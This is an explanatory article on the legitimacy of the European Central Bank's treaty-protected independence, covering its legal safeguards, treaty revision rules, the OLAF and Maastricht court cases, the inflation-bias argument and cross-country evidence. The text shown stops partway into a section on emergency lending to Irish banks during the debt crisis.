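# Legitimacy disputes over the treaty-based independence of the European Central Bank

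## How the treaties protect the European Central Bank, and who can change them

The European Central Bank (ECB) is the central bank of the 21 European Union countries that use the euro. It opened in 1998 and took over their monetary policy on 1 January 1999. Its main decision-making body sets the interest rates that govern borrowing in euros, and since 2010 the bank has also bought enough government bonds to change what governments pay on their debts. No government or parliament may instruct the members of that body. Many democracies have an independent central bank, often under a law that the national parliament can amend, but the ECB's independence is part of a treaty among 27 states that no single parliament can repeal.

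Legitimacy is the rightfulness of a power. One can judge it by who authorised the power (input), what the power achieves (output) and how its holder decides (procedure). The ECB has faced challenges on all three counts. The German Constitutional Court examined the plan for the bank in 1993, and in 2020 it held that the bank had exceeded its powers. During the debt crisis that began in 2010, critics objected to the conditions the bank set for elected governments. In 2026, France argued over cancelling public debt.

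### Interest rates, reserves and bonds

A central bank issues a currency and keeps accounts for commercial banks, which use the balances, called reserves, to pay one another. It pays interest on reserves and lends more of them against collateral. A commercial bank has little reason to lend elsewhere for less than it can earn without risk at the central bank, so other short-term rates follow the rate on reserves, and the cost of mortgages and business loans then follows those rates. When borrowing costs more, households and firms spend less and prices rise more slowly.

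Bond purchases affect longer-term interest rates. If the Bank of Spain buys €100 million of Spanish government bonds from a commercial bank, it pays by adding €100 million to that bank's reserve account. This entry creates new reserves, so the money does not come from taxpayers or from another account. The Bank of Spain's assets rise by €100 million (the bonds), and so do its liabilities (the reserves). If a pension fund sells the bonds instead, the fund's bank receives the reserves and credits the fund with a deposit of the same size.

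When a central bank buys large amounts of government bonds, their prices rise and their yields fall. A bond that pays €3 a year for ever yields 3 per cent at a price of €100 and 2.5 per cent at €120. The next time the government borrows, it can offer investors the lower rate, although the central bank has lent it nothing directly. Bond purchases have caused much more litigation than interest rates because of this side effect. The legal power to buy bonds comes from Articles 17 and 18 of the Statute of the European System of Central Banks, which allow the ECB and the national central banks to keep accounts for banks and to buy and sell securities outright. The Statute is a protocol with the same rank as the EU treaties.

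The ECB and the central banks of the euro countries form the Eurosystem, which conducts monetary policy under Article 282 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). The national central banks own all of the ECB's capital, in shares based equally on their country's population and economic output. They carry out most of the Eurosystem's operations and must follow the ECB's guidelines and instructions. The ECB can take a national central bank that disobeys to the Court of Justice of the European Union (the Court of Justice), the highest court on EU law. Frank Elderson, a member of the ECB's Executive Board, noted in *The rule of law as a constitutional pillar of European central banking* (2025) that the ECB has never done so.

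The ECB's main decision-making body, the Governing Council, has 27 members: the 21 governors of the euro countries' central banks and the six members of the Executive Board, which consists of the president, the vice-president and four others and runs the bank from day to day. Only 21 members can vote at a time. The six board members always have a vote, and the governors rotate the other 15. The five governors from the countries with the largest economies and banking sectors share four votes, so each votes 80 per cent of the time. The other 16 share 11 votes, so each votes about 69 per cent of the time. If a 22nd country adopts the euro, the governors will rotate in three groups under the Statute, and those from the six smallest countries will vote only half the time.

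The ECB's Governing Council decides by simple majority, and the president breaks ties. On interest rates and bond purchases all votes count equally, so the governor of Malta's central bank, when it is Malta's turn to vote, counts as much as the president of Germany's. Votes are weighted by each national central bank's share of the ECB's capital only on a few financial matters, such as the ECB's capital and the division of its profits, and on these the Executive Board members' votes have zero weight. Equal votes make sense if the governors decide as experts for the whole euro area, but they are harder to justify if the governors represent their countries, because a German citizen would then have a far smaller share in the decision than a Maltese one.

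### The rules that shield the bank

In 1998 the European Monetary Institute, the ECB's forerunner, distinguished between institutional, personal and financial independence. *Emperor's New Clothes*, an article on the ECB's institutional design, cites this distinction and counts the ECB among the world's most politically independent central banks because its independence has constitutional status.

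Article 130 of the TFEU guarantees the ECB's institutional independence. The ECB, the national central banks and the members of their decision-making bodies may neither seek nor take instructions from EU institutions, governments or anybody else. The EU institutions and the governments undertake not to try to influence those members in their work. Article 282(3) adds that the ECB is independent in exercising its powers and managing its finances, and Article 7 of the Statute repeats the ban on instructions almost word for word. None of these provisions defines when a minister's public criticism becomes an attempt at influence.

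Article 127 makes price stability the bank's primary objective. "Without prejudice" to it, the bank must support the general economic policies in the Union, with a view to secondary objectives that include full employment and a better environment. The Governing Council therefore may not accept lasting high inflation for the sake of jobs, but if two measures serve price stability equally well, it may choose the one that does more for employment. The article gives no figure for price stability. The Governing Council set one itself, since 2021 an inflation rate of 2 per cent over the medium term, so others judge the bank's results against a target it chose. The article does not rank the secondary objectives, which leaves the bank a good deal of room to decide which of them to pursue and how far.

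Two prohibitions keep the ECB and the member states financially separate. Under Article 123, neither the ECB nor a national central bank may lend to governments or other public bodies, or buy debt instruments directly from them. Lawyers call this monetary financing. It would let a government spend without raising taxes or persuading investors, which usually causes inflation. The article does not cover government bonds that the ECB buys from a bank or fund that already owns them, but these purchases can still make borrowing cheaper for the government concerned. Courts have therefore attached conditions to them to stop the ECB from circumventing the ban. Orphal and colleagues (2022) criticise this broad reading of the ban in *Interest rates, not the money supply*, arguing that the courts relied on a monetarist theory that misdescribes how central banks influence demand and prices.

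Under the other prohibition, in Article 125, neither the Union nor any member state is liable for another state's debts or may assume them, except for joint guarantees on a specific project. A euro country in financial trouble therefore cannot issue its own currency, borrow from its central bank or make other member states pay its debts. Investors know this and charge weaker borrowers higher interest. A country's spread is the gap between the interest rate on its bonds and the rate on Germany's, and most of the later disputes concern what the ECB may do about spreads.

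Personal independence starts with the appointment of the Executive Board, under Article 283. The Council of the European Union, in *Appointment of the European Central Bank executive board*, divides the procedure into six steps. Euro countries propose candidates, and the Eurogroup, the meeting of their finance ministers, agrees on one. The Council, made up of national ministers, then makes a recommendation to the European Council, the body of heads of state and government. The European Council consults the European Parliament and the Governing Council, and both give their opinions. Finally, the leaders of the euro countries decide. At least 16 of the 21 must vote in favour, and they must represent at least 65 per cent of the euro area's population. Six countries can therefore block a candidate, but the Parliament cannot, because it only has a right to be consulted. In March 2026 the European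 Council appointed Boris Vujčić as vice-president through this procedure.

Executive Board members serve a single eight-year term, so they have no reason to seek governments' favour to win reappointment. The leaders who appoint them cannot remove them or request their removal. Only the Court of Justice can remove a member early, at the request of the Governing Council or the Executive Board, and only if the member no longer meets the conditions for the job or is guilty of serious misconduct.

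National governors have weaker protection than Executive Board members. Each country appoints its own governor by its own procedure, for a term of at least five years. The Statute does not bar a second term, so governors who want one may have a motive to please their government, which Executive Board members do not have. A country may dismiss its governor on the same two grounds that apply to the board, but the governor or the Governing Council can challenge the dismissal before the Court of Justice within two months. Elderson called this the only case in which EU law lets the court annul a national measure outright.

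The financial guarantee prevents legislatures from using the ECB's budget to influence it. The bank's money comes from capital paid in by the national central banks and from income on its own operations, and it receives nothing from the EU budget. Its Governing Council approves its accounts.

### What it would take to weaken independence

Entrenchment means fixing a rule in law that an ordinary legislative majority cannot change. The EU treaties entrench the ECB's independence, so a government that wanted finance ministers to be able to overrule the bank on interest rates would have to follow Article 48 of the Treaty on European Union. The article's ordinary revision procedure runs as follows.

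1. The government submits its proposal to the Council, which passes it to the European Council and notifies the national parliaments. The European Parliament and the Commission, the EU's executive, can also make such proposals.
2. The European Council consults the Parliament and the Commission and decides by simple majority whether to examine the idea. Because the change affects monetary institutions, the ECB has a right to give its view too.
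3. A convention of national parliamentarians, government leaders, members of the European Parliament and the Commission works out a recommendation by consensus. For smaller changes the European Council can skip this step if the Parliament agrees.
4. A conference of all the governments settles the text by common accord.
5. All 27 member states ratify it under their own constitutions.

Each state can veto a treaty change twice, first through its government at the conference and again at ratification, which may require approval by parliament or voters. Irish voters rejected the Lisbon Treaty in 2008, delaying it until they approved it in a second referendum the next year. If four fifths of the states (22) have ratified a change after two years and others are in difficulty, the matter returns to the European Council, but it cannot override the states that have not ratified.

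Six of the 27 EU member states do not use the euro: Czechia, Denmark, Hungary, Poland, Romania and Sweden. Their central bank governors have no seat on the ECB's Governing Council, and its decisions do not set their interest rates, yet each of the six can block a change to the ECB's independence. *När spelreglerna skrivs om*, from the Swedish Institute for European Policy Studies (SIEPS), describes the ordinary procedure for changing the treaties as long and politically sensitive, and reports that several member states, including Sweden, resist using it.

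Article 48 also has a simplified procedure, which needs no convention or conference. It is faster, but the European Council must still be unanimous and every member state must approve. *Revision of EU treaties*, the EU's official summary, confirms that both procedures require the states to agree unanimously. The simplified procedure can amend only Part Three of the TFEU and cannot enlarge the Union's powers. Articles 123, 125, 127 and 130 are in Part Three, but Articles 282 to 284 are in Part Six, and the Statute is a separate protocol. Deleting Article 130 by the simplified procedure would therefore leave in force Article 282(3) and Article 7 of the Statute, which provide much the same guarantee. Only the ordinary procedure could remove that guarantee entirely.

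| Rule | Where it is | Easiest route to a full change |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions | Articles 130 and 282(3) TFEU; Statute, Article 7 | Ordinary revision |
| Price stability first | Articles 127 and 282(2) TFEU; Statute, Article 2 | Ordinary revision |
| No monetary financing | Article 123 TFEU; Statute, Article 21 | Ordinary revision |
| No liability for other states' debts | Article 125 TFEU | Simplified revision, with approval by all 27 |
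| Single eight-year board terms | Article 283 TFEU; Statute, Article 11.2 | Ordinary revision |
| Grounds for dismissal | Statute, Articles 11.4 and 14.2 | Ordinary revision |
| Votes in the Governing Council | Statute, Article 10.2 | Unanimous European Council, with approval by all 27 |
| Power to buy and sell securities | Statute, Article 18 | EU legislation by the Parliament and the Council |

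The last row is a fairly important exception. Under Article 129(3) TFEU, the Parliament and the Council can amend 16 listed provisions of the Statute by the ordinary legislative procedure, the usual way of making EU law. They need either a recommendation from the ECB, on which the Governing Council must be unanimous, or a proposal from the Commission, on which they must consult the ECB. Most of the provisions cover technical matters such as statistics, payment systems, accounting and staff, but the list also includes Article 18, the basis for bond purchases. In principle, the EU's legislature could therefore narrow the bank's tools without amending the treaties. It could not use that power to dictate a particular purchase or sale, because Article 130 would still apply.

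Treaty change in this field is possible when all the member states want it. In 2011 the European Council used the simplified procedure to add a paragraph to Article 136 TFEU confirming that the euro countries could set up a permanent rescue fund. The amendment took effect only in May 2013, after Czechia, which does not use the euro, became the last state to ratify it. Adding to the ECB's tasks can be easier than reducing its independence. Article 127(6) lets the Council, if unanimous, give the ECB tasks in supervising commercial banks without treaty revision, as it did in 2013.

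The US Federal Reserve has much weaker legal protection than the ECB. It rests on the Federal Reserve Act of 1913, an ordinary statute that Congress can amend with the president's signature, or over a veto with a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Congress amended the act in 1977 to add maximum employment and stable prices to the central bank's objectives, with neither ranked above the other, and in 2010 to restrict emergency lending to individual firms. The German Bundesbank, on which the ECB's founders drew heavily, was in a similar position before the euro. Germany's constitution required the federation to have a central bank, but the bank's freedom from government instructions came from the Bundesbank Act of 1957, which a simple majority in parliament could have changed. The bank's standing with the German public made any such attempt risky.

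When Congress leaves the Federal Reserve Act unchanged for years, one can infer that it at least tolerates the arrangement, because it could have changed it. The same inference is weak for the ECB, because a large majority of Europeans, or of European governments, could want a different mandate and still be unable to get it.

### A bank without a single principal

A principal is a person or body that delegates a power to an agent and can direct, correct or replace that agent. Congress comes close to being the Federal Reserve's principal. Several bodies each hold part of that role for the ECB, but none of them can direct it.

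The European Council appoints the Executive Board but can neither reappoint nor dismiss its members. Replacing the whole board would change only six of the 27 members of the Governing Council. The other 21 are governors, each chosen by a different national authority, which may not tell the governor how to vote.

Several bodies can obtain information from the ECB and put some pressure on it, but none of them can change its decisions. Under Article 284, the ECB sends an annual report to the European Parliament, the Council, the Commission and the European Council. Its president presents the report to the Parliament, which may debate it, and the Parliament's committees can ask to hear board members. The president of the Council and a member of the Commission may attend meetings of the Governing Council without a vote, and the president of the Council may submit a motion for it to discuss. The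 Statute also requires reports at least every quarter and a financial statement every week. External auditors, whom the Council approves, may examine all the books, while the EU's Court of Auditors may examine only the operational efficiency of the bank's management.

Courts can annul an ECB decision only on legal grounds. Article 263 lets any member state, the Parliament, the Council or the Commission sue the ECB within two months for lack of competence, breach of an essential procedural requirement, breach of the treaties or misuse of powers. Private persons can normally sue only over an act that is addressed to them or that concerns them directly and individually, which a general monetary decision hardly ever does. They can instead sue in a national court, which may refer questions about an ECB measure to the Court of Justice, as happened in the German disputes over bond purchases. According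 to Elderson, the ECB is among the central banks that most often have to defend themselves in court, whereas most others are practically exempt from judicial review of their monetary policy. He has an interest in presenting the bank as accountable, but the later cases support his claim about how often it is sued. A judge who finds a measure unlawful cannot choose the interest rate or the purchase that should replace it.

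The 27 member states acting together are the closest thing the ECB has to a principal. They delegated its powers and can change them, but only unanimously, so a single state that likes the present rules can keep them in place even if the other 26 want to change them.

### The anti-fraud office case

The ECB once came close to arguing that its independence put it outside the reach of EU legislation altogether. In 1999 the Commission set up the European Anti-Fraud Office (OLAF, from its French initials), and the Parliament and the Council gave it power by regulation to investigate inside every body established under the treaties. In October of that year the ECB decided that its own internal department would conduct such investigations in the bank. The Commission sued to have that decision annulled.

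In *Commission v ECB* (case C-11/00), the ECB argued before the Court of Justice that the regulation did not cover it and was unlawful if it did. The regulation protected the Community's financial interests, and the bank argued that these did not include its own finances because it had its own budget. It also objected that the legislature had not consulted it. Above all, the bank claimed that its independence extended beyond monetary policy to its internal organisation. It argued that because OLAF was a department of the Commission, even the threat of an investigation could put pressure on members of the Governing Council. The ECB conceded that the likelihood of such pressure was "extremely small", but it argued that financial markets needed complete confidence and that even the appearance of influence could do harm.

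The Court of Justice (2003) rejected all of these arguments and annulled the ECB's decision. It found that the bank "falls squarely within the Community framework" because the treaty created it and its objectives serve those of the Community. The duty to consult the bank applied to matters in which it had specific tasks, and fraud prevention was not such a matter. The judges also held that the treaty protects the bank's independence so that it can carry out its tasks, but that this independence does not exempt it from every rule of Community law. The bank had not shown how fraud investigations would hinder those tasks. OLAF also had guarantees of its own independence and could open an investigation only on sufficiently serious suspicion.

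*Court of Justice Oversight Over the European Central Bank* (Goebel, 2005) treats the ruling as an important constitutional precedent. In Goebel's reading, the court rejected the bank's claim to "virtual autonomy" and defined its independence as functional, tied to the tasks for which the treaty grants it. In *Judgement of the European Court of Justice on OLAF case* (2003), the ECB accepted the result within three weeks and promised to adapt its internal rules. It also welcomed the judges' statement that the treaty's drafters had clearly intended the bank to carry out its tasks independently. The case was easy in one respect, since nobody claimed that a fraud inquiry would alter an interest rate. The judges did not have to decide the much harder question of how closely a court may examine a monetary decision itself.

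## The 1993 Maastricht judgment and the original case for an unelected central bank

The German Constitutional Court (the Bundesverfassungsgericht, also translated as the Federal Constitutional Court) was the first court to rule on the ECB's independence, almost five years before the bank opened. In February 1992 the twelve states of the European Community had signed the Maastricht Treaty, which founded the European Union and set out the plan for a single currency. The Bundestag, Germany's elected parliament, approved the treaty that December by 543 of the 568 votes cast. Opponents took the matter to the court, and Germany's president waited for its ruling before signing the ratification. The judges let the treaty stand on 12 October 1993, and it took effect on 1 November.

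In its 1993 Maastricht judgment (*BVerfGE 89, 155*), Germany's constitutional court explained why a democracy may hand monetary policy to unelected officials. The court also reserved a power that it used in its 2020 ruling on an ECB bond-buying programme.

### What the right to vote protects

The main complainant, Manfred Brunner, had been a senior official at the European Commission and had led the liberal FDP in Bavaria. He objected to many parts of the treaty, including the loss of the Deutsche Mark, but the court admitted only his claim under Article 38 of the constitution, which guarantees the right to vote for the Bundestag. Four German members of the European Parliament complained separately and demanded a referendum, but the court held that the constitution gave them no individual right to one.

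Article 38 governs elections, but the judges held that it also protects their purpose, which is to let voters authorise public power and influence its use. If the Bundestag gave away most of its powers, Germans could still vote but would decide very little by voting. Article 79(3) of the constitution forbids any amendment to the core of democracy, so such a transfer would be unconstitutional even if two thirds of the Bundestag supported it. Because the right under Article 38 belongs to each voter, an ordinary citizen could now challenge a transfer of powers to the EU.

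The judges did not think the European Parliament could make up for the loss. They thought democracy needs a continuing public debate in which parties, associations and the press help to form opinion, and that citizens must be able to communicate in their own language with those who govern them. Europe had too little of this in 1993, although it could develop. For now, the EU drew its legitimacy mainly from national parliaments, so the Bundestag had to keep substantial tasks.

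### Why the judges accepted an independent ECB

The German Constitutional Court admitted that monetary policy was a hard case under this test. It found that the ECB's independence left the Bundestag and voters with almost no influence over an essential field of policy. The value of money affects everyone's freedom to plan and trade, and the quantity of money affects public budgets and everything they pay for. Legislators could regain control only by changing the treaty.

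The court accepted this restriction of democracy partly because the constitution provided for it. In December 1992 the legislature had amended Article 88 to let Germany transfer the Bundesbank's tasks to an ECB that was independent and committed above all to price stability. But Article 79(3) also limits constitutional amendments, so the judges needed a substantive reason as well. They argued that an independent central bank is more likely to protect the currency's value than governments and parliaments, which depend on money for their own spending and on short-term political approval for their survival. The judges held that German experience had proved this and that scholarship confirmed it, but they cited no study. They added that the justification could not extend to other fields of policy.

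German experience supported the judges' reasoning less than they assumed. That experience came from the Bundesbank, whose independence the Bundestag could have ended by a simple majority. The Bundesbank's record is therefore evidence for making a central bank independent, but much weaker evidence for putting that independence beyond the reach of every national legislature.

### The conditions, and the power to review EU acts

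The court described the monetary union as a *Stabilitätsgemeinschaft*, a community committed to stable money, and held that the Bundestag had consented only to a union of that kind. If the union failed to preserve stability, the treaty would not, in the last resort, prevent Germany from leaving. The judges also held that Germany would not enter the euro automatically. Countries first had to meet convergence criteria on inflation, budget deficits, exchange rates and interest rates, and a majority of other states could not relax these without German consent. The government had promised to secure the legislature's backing before the final step.

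Helmut Schlesinger, the Bundesbank's president, told the court that a monetary union could ultimately work only with a political union that controlled the main areas of public finance. The judges regarded this as a political question and held that elected bodies would have to make a new decision if the euro turned out to need a political union.

The stability condition proved hard to enforce. In 1998 complainants argued that Germany was about to adopt the euro without the strict compliance that the 1993 judgment required. The Federal Constitutional Court (1998) rejected their complaints. It held that owning money does not entitle a citizen to judicial review of the decision to adopt the euro, for which parliament shares responsibility.

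The court's power to review EU acts proved more durable. The EU has only the powers that the member states confer on it. The judges held in 1993 that if an EU body went beyond what the Bundestag had approved, its act would not bind anyone in Germany and German authorities could not apply it. The German Constitutional Court itself would check whether an EU act was ultra vires, meaning beyond the conferred powers. The court had referred to such limits in decisions of 1981 and 1987, but now it tied them to the citizen's right to vote. It also warned EU institutions not to interpret their powers so broadly that they in effect changed the treaty.

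The Federal Constitutional Court reasoned that the Bundestag's consent connects German voters to the EU, so an act outside that consent has no democratic basis in Germany. But the Court of Justice interprets EU law for all member states. If each national court could also decide what the treaties permit, the same ECB measure might be lawful in one euro country and void in another. *Constitutional Reservations against Maastricht Dismissed* (1993), a briefing for the German cabinet by the German Foreign Office and Federal Ministry of Finance, noted that the judges had not examined the procedural questions this raised. In its 2009 judgment on the Lisbon Treaty, the Federal Constitutional Court restated its review power, citing the 1993 ruling.

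### Why a government might produce inflation for nothing

The economic argument for the exception concerns promises that a government has a motive to break. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed this problem in 1977, and Robert Barro and David Gordon developed the inflation version in 1983.

Unions and firms agree wages in advance, on the basis of the inflation they expect. If inflation then turns out higher, real wages fall, firms hire more people and output rises for a while. Let π be inflation, πᵉ expected inflation and y output above its normal level, all in per cent. Then

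y = b(π − πᵉ)

where b measures how strongly a surprise raises output. The government would like zero inflation and k per cent of extra output, perhaps because an election is near. It puts a weight λ on output and tries to minimise the loss

L = ½π² + ½λ(y − k)²

The outcome follows in three steps.

1. Unions and firms form their expectation πᵉ and fix wages.
2. The government chooses π, taking πᵉ as given. Substituting for y and setting the derivative of L to zero gives π = λb[k − b(π − πᵉ)]. The left side is the cost of a little more inflation, and the right side is the value of the output it brings.
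3. Unions and firms know the government's motives and can work out its choice, so they expect the inflation that they get. With πᵉ = π, the term b(π − πᵉ) disappears. What remains is π = λbk, and y = 0.

If λ = 0.5, b = 1 and k = 4, the government produces inflation of 0.5 × 1 × 4 = 2 per cent and no extra output. Economists call this the inflation bias.

A promise of zero inflation would not help, because the government would gain by breaking it. If people believed the promise, keeping it would leave the government with a loss of 4. Inflation of 1.33 per cent would raise output by the same amount and cut the loss to 2.67. People foresee this and expect 2 per cent inflation, so the government ends with a loss of 6. Returning to zero inflation at that point would push output 2 per cent below normal and raise the loss to 9.

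Suppose instead that the law gives the decision to a central bank that puts no weight on extra output, so its λ is 0. People then expect zero inflation and get it. Output is the same as before, and the loss, measured by the government's standard, falls from 6 to 4.

The argument depends on k, because a government content with normal output has no motive to create surprise inflation, and the bias disappears. The model also leaves out shocks such as a banking crisis, in which a central bank that ignored output would let a recession deepen. A national statute would be enough to secure independence, without a treaty, as long as the government could not easily take back control of interest rates. The model supports independence only where governments want too much inflation, and it offers little guidance when inflation is below target or when one country's bond spread is rising.

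### What the cross-country evidence shows

The best-known test, Alesina and Summers's *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, appeared in 1993, the same year as the judgment. For 16 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, they compared a score for the central bank's independence with the country's economic record, including its average inflation from 1955 to 1988. Countries with politically controlled central banks tended to have higher and more variable inflation, but Alesina and Summers found little evidence that political control affected the level or variability of growth, unemployment or real interest rates. This fits the model, in which independence lowers inflation without lowering average output.

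Researchers built such scores from central bank laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance*, a 2007 review for the US Congress, describes an early index by Bade and Parkin that ran from 1 to 4. A central bank scored 4 for policy if it had the final say and the government did not appoint its whole board. Germany and Switzerland scored 4. The following figures come from the review's compilation of average annual inflation in 18 industrial countries.

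| Country | 1970–79 | 1980–89 | 1990–99 | 2000–06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 4.9% | 2.9% | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| Switzerland | 5.0% | 3.3% | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| United States | 7.1% | 5.6% | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| Japan | 9.1% | 2.5% | 1.2% | −0.4% |
| United Kingdom | 12.6% | 7.4% | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Italy | 12.5% | 11.8% | 4.1% | 2.5% |
| Spain | 14.1% | 10.6% | 4.2% | 3.3% |
| Ireland | 12.7% | 9.9% | 2.3% | 3.6% |
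| Average of all 18 | 9.7% | 8.1% | 3.2% | 2.2% |

Germany and Switzerland did far better than the average in the 1970s, when all these countries faced the same rises in oil prices. Japan doesn't fit the case for independence as well, because its inflation in the 1980s was lower than Germany's, although the law that made its central bank independent took effect only in 1998.

Later studies often confirmed the correlation but less often explained it. Jonsson's *Institutions and Macroeconomic Outcomes* found lower inflation where central banks were more independent, especially under floating exchange rates, in a study of 18 OECD countries over three decades. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, by Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, covered 72 countries over four decades. It found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial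 countries but not in developing ones, where inflation was more closely related to the turnover of central bank governors. By contrast, *More effective than we thought* (2020), by Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez, found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in 118 developing countries from 1980 to 2013.

The main objection is that a public that dislikes inflation may both demand an independent central bank and punish governments that let prices rise. If so, Germany would have had low inflation under many different laws. Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, criticised other researchers for treating countries' choices of central bank as if they were random. He looked for the source of independence in the financial sector, whose opposition to inflation can protect a central bank from politicians.

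In the Congressional Research Service's review, limits on lending to the government seemed to account for most of the link between central bank independence and low inflation, while isolating the bank's board from politics had a negligible effect. If that is right, the ECB's ban on monetary financing does more for price stability than its ban on instructions, although critics find the second ban hardest to reconcile with democracy. The evidence as a whole supports the German judges' belief that independence and low inflation go together in rich countries, but does not prove it, and none of the early studies could include a central bank shared by many states.

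### Delegation, results and consent

Even if independence lowers inflation, whoever chooses it must have the right to do so. Giandomenico Majone, in *Europe's 'Democratic Deficit'* (1998), argued that democracies may legitimately delegate tasks meant to make everyone better off, but that elected majorities should make decisions that take from some to give to others. Andrew Moravcsik, in *In Defence of the 'Democratic Deficit'* (2002), added that the EU specialises in work that national democracies also insulate from voters, such as central banking and constitutional adjudication. On this view, the ECB is an ordinary delegation made at the European level.

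The comparison is fair for appointments and day-to-day freedom. It is weaker on revocation, because most national parliaments can take back the task they delegated, but no parliament can take it back from the ECB. Majone's distinction is also hard to apply, because an interest rate rise that keeps prices stable for everybody also moves income from borrowers to savers. Defenders can reply that these effects even out over time, which is often plausible within one national economy.

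In *Governing in Europe* (1999), Fritz Scharpf distinguished input from output legitimacy, and in later work he argued that a single interest rate could not deliver good results for very different economies. From June 2003 to December 2005 the ECB's main rate was 2 per cent. Subtracting each country's average inflation for 2000–06 gives a real rate of about 0.3 per cent in Germany, which had high unemployment and needed a lower rate, and about −1.6 per cent in Ireland, which had a property boom and needed a higher one.

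Any large currency area has some version of this problem. The Bundesbank also set one interest rate for rich and poor regions, but Germans in all of them elected the same parliament, which could support a struggling region from a common budget or change the law on the bank. Scharpf's objection is strongest when a single rate keeps hurting the same countries and they have no common legislature to turn to. A defender of the ECB can answer that every country accepted this risk when it ratified the treaty, and that Irish voters approved the treaty in a 1992 referendum. By the ECB's first months, people were already disputing how much that consent covered.

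### Buiter and Issing on secret votes

In *Alice in Euroland* (1999), Willem Buiter described legitimacy as the ECB's Achilles heel. He supported the single currency and sat on the Bank of England's rate-setting committee. He pointed out that parliaments and voters had to accept or reject a huge document as a whole, so their approval of the treaty was not approval of everything in it. He would have voted for it himself, though he believed it needed major repair. In his view, a central bank that politicians cannot instruct owes the public a full account of how it decides, and he wanted the ECB to publish its members' votes, its inflation forecast and minutes that did not name the speakers.

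Otmar Issing, a member of the ECB's first Executive Board, argued that votes should stay secret because the Statute makes the Governing Council's proceedings confidential. He also feared that governors would be pressed to vote for their own country's interests. In his view, accountability depended mostly on whether the bank kept prices stable. In *The Eurosystem*, his reply to Buiter, Issing (1999) added that policymakers must select information and interpret it within a coherent framework, so releasing more of it does not by itself make policy clearer.

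Buiter answered the legal point by noting that the Statute lets the Governing Council publish the outcome of its deliberations, which could include the votes. Contrary to Issing, he thought secrecy would worsen the problem of national pressure. With so many people in the room, governments would learn within minutes how everyone had voted, and the Belgian governor had already disclosed votes in February 1999. Secrecy would hide the votes only from the public and the European Parliament, so a governor who gave in to his government would never have to explain himself. Buiter also argued that the bank could not yet be judged by its results, because it had been setting policy for barely two months and might need decades to build up a record.

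Buiter had the stronger argument on minutes and forecasts, but Issing's point about votes was stronger than Buiter allowed, at least for the governors. A finance minister who privately knows how a governor voted can apply some pressure, but a newspaper that prints the vote can turn it into a test of national loyalty. Governors, unlike Executive Board members, may also want a second term. According to European Sources Online, Christopher Huhne, a British member of the European Parliament, argued that publishing votes would also help keep the minutes honest.

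The bank later made some concessions. Prospect's *Brussels diary* credited Huhne and the Parliament's economic committee with getting it to promise to publish the forecasts. Since 2015 the ECB has also published an account of each monetary policy meeting, without names or individual votes.

### Choices that the treaty makers left open

Openness lets the public see how a central bank uses its discretion, but it does not settle how much discretion the bank should have. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, set out conditions for delegation in *Unelected Power* (2018). He wrote that society should have settled on a goal, and that legislators should be able to state it clearly enough to monitor. Delegation should solve a real problem of broken promises, with tools that people can expect to work. The unelected body should not have to make major choices about distribution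 or values, and the law should establish in advance what happens in an emergency.

Setting interest rates to keep inflation low meets most of these conditions, but the ECB's legal framework meets the others less well. The bank chose its own inflation target, and the treaty has no general rules on who makes decisions if a crisis takes the bank to the limits of its mandate. Tucker's approach also assumes that a legislature can review and correct the delegation, but no legislature can rewrite the ECB's objectives.

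De Boer and van 't Klooster (2020) challenge the original case most directly in *The ECB, the courts and the issue of democratic legitimacy after Weiss*. They accept that a democracy may bind itself, and argue that an independent central bank can be legitimate if elected legislators first decide what it should aim at and which tools it may use. In the early 1990s the ECB seemed to meet this condition because most policymakers believed that monetary policy could not change output in the long run and that only one level of interest rates fitted the economy's potential. Finding that level looked like a technical job with little room for political choice.

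The legal text was always looser than that. It lets the ECB trade a wide range of assets, whereas the Bundesbank Act listed the permitted ones in detail, down to their maturities. After 2008 the ECB had to decide whether to buy government bonds in a market panic, and what to do once interest rates were near zero and could hardly fall further. The mandate gave almost no guidance on either question, and the answers had large effects on governments and citizens. De Boer and van 't Klooster call such cases "authorization gaps". The bank may be acting lawfully in these cases, but it can no longer claim that elected legislators made the important choice.

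One can object that the gaps were deliberate. The central bankers who drafted the Statute in 1990 explained that they had left the tools open so that the bank could respond to changing markets, and the member states ratified the result. Legislators often grant broad powers to deal with events they cannot foresee, and those powers still apply when such events occur. De Boer and van 't Klooster also concede that ordinary interest rate policy was never purely technical. When the Bundesbank raised rates in 1992 to contain inflation after German reunification, it helped to push much of Europe into recession. If central banks have always made political choices, the crisis after 2008 mainly changed the scale of those choices.

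This objection supports the bank's legal powers better than it supports its legitimacy. In 1993 the German judges accepted the loss of parliamentary control for the specific task of protecting the value of money, and refused to extend the exception to other fields. A broad grant of discretion may be valid, but it needs a different justification from the one they gave.

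## Ireland, Italy and Greece, 2010 to 2015: the bank sets conditions for elected governments

During the debt crisis, the ECB used its discretion in a way that few people had foreseen in 1993. Banks in Ireland and Greece could stay open only with central bank loans that the Governing Council could stop, and in August 2011 Italy badly needed a buyer for its bonds. The ECB's president wrote confidentially to the Irish and Italian governments, listing what they should do. The ECB sent Greece no such list in 2015, but it froze emergency lending to Greek banks a week before a referendum there.

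### Emergency loans to Irish banks

Commercial banks normally borrow from the Eurosystem against collateral that meets common standards. When a solvent bank runs out of such collateral, its national central bank can lend to it through emergency liquidity assistance (ELA) and bear the risk itself. Article 14.4 of the Statute lets the Governing Council restrict this lending by a two-thirds majority if it interferes with the Eurosystem's tasks. The ECB (2014) stressed in its reply to a European Parliament questionnaire that ELA is a national task and that national supervisors judge whether a bank is solvent. But a country whose banks rely on ELA depends on the Governing Council not objecting.

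Irish banks had financed a construction boom that collapsed in 2008. That September the government guaranteed the banks' liabilities for two years, without coordinating with its European partners. When the guarantee expired, investors lost confidence in both the banks and the state. The ECB's *Irish letters* reports that Eurosystem lending to Irish banks, including ELA, rose from about €90 billion in January 2010 to about €140 billion in November, around 85 per cent of Irish GDP and a quarter of all the ECB's lending.

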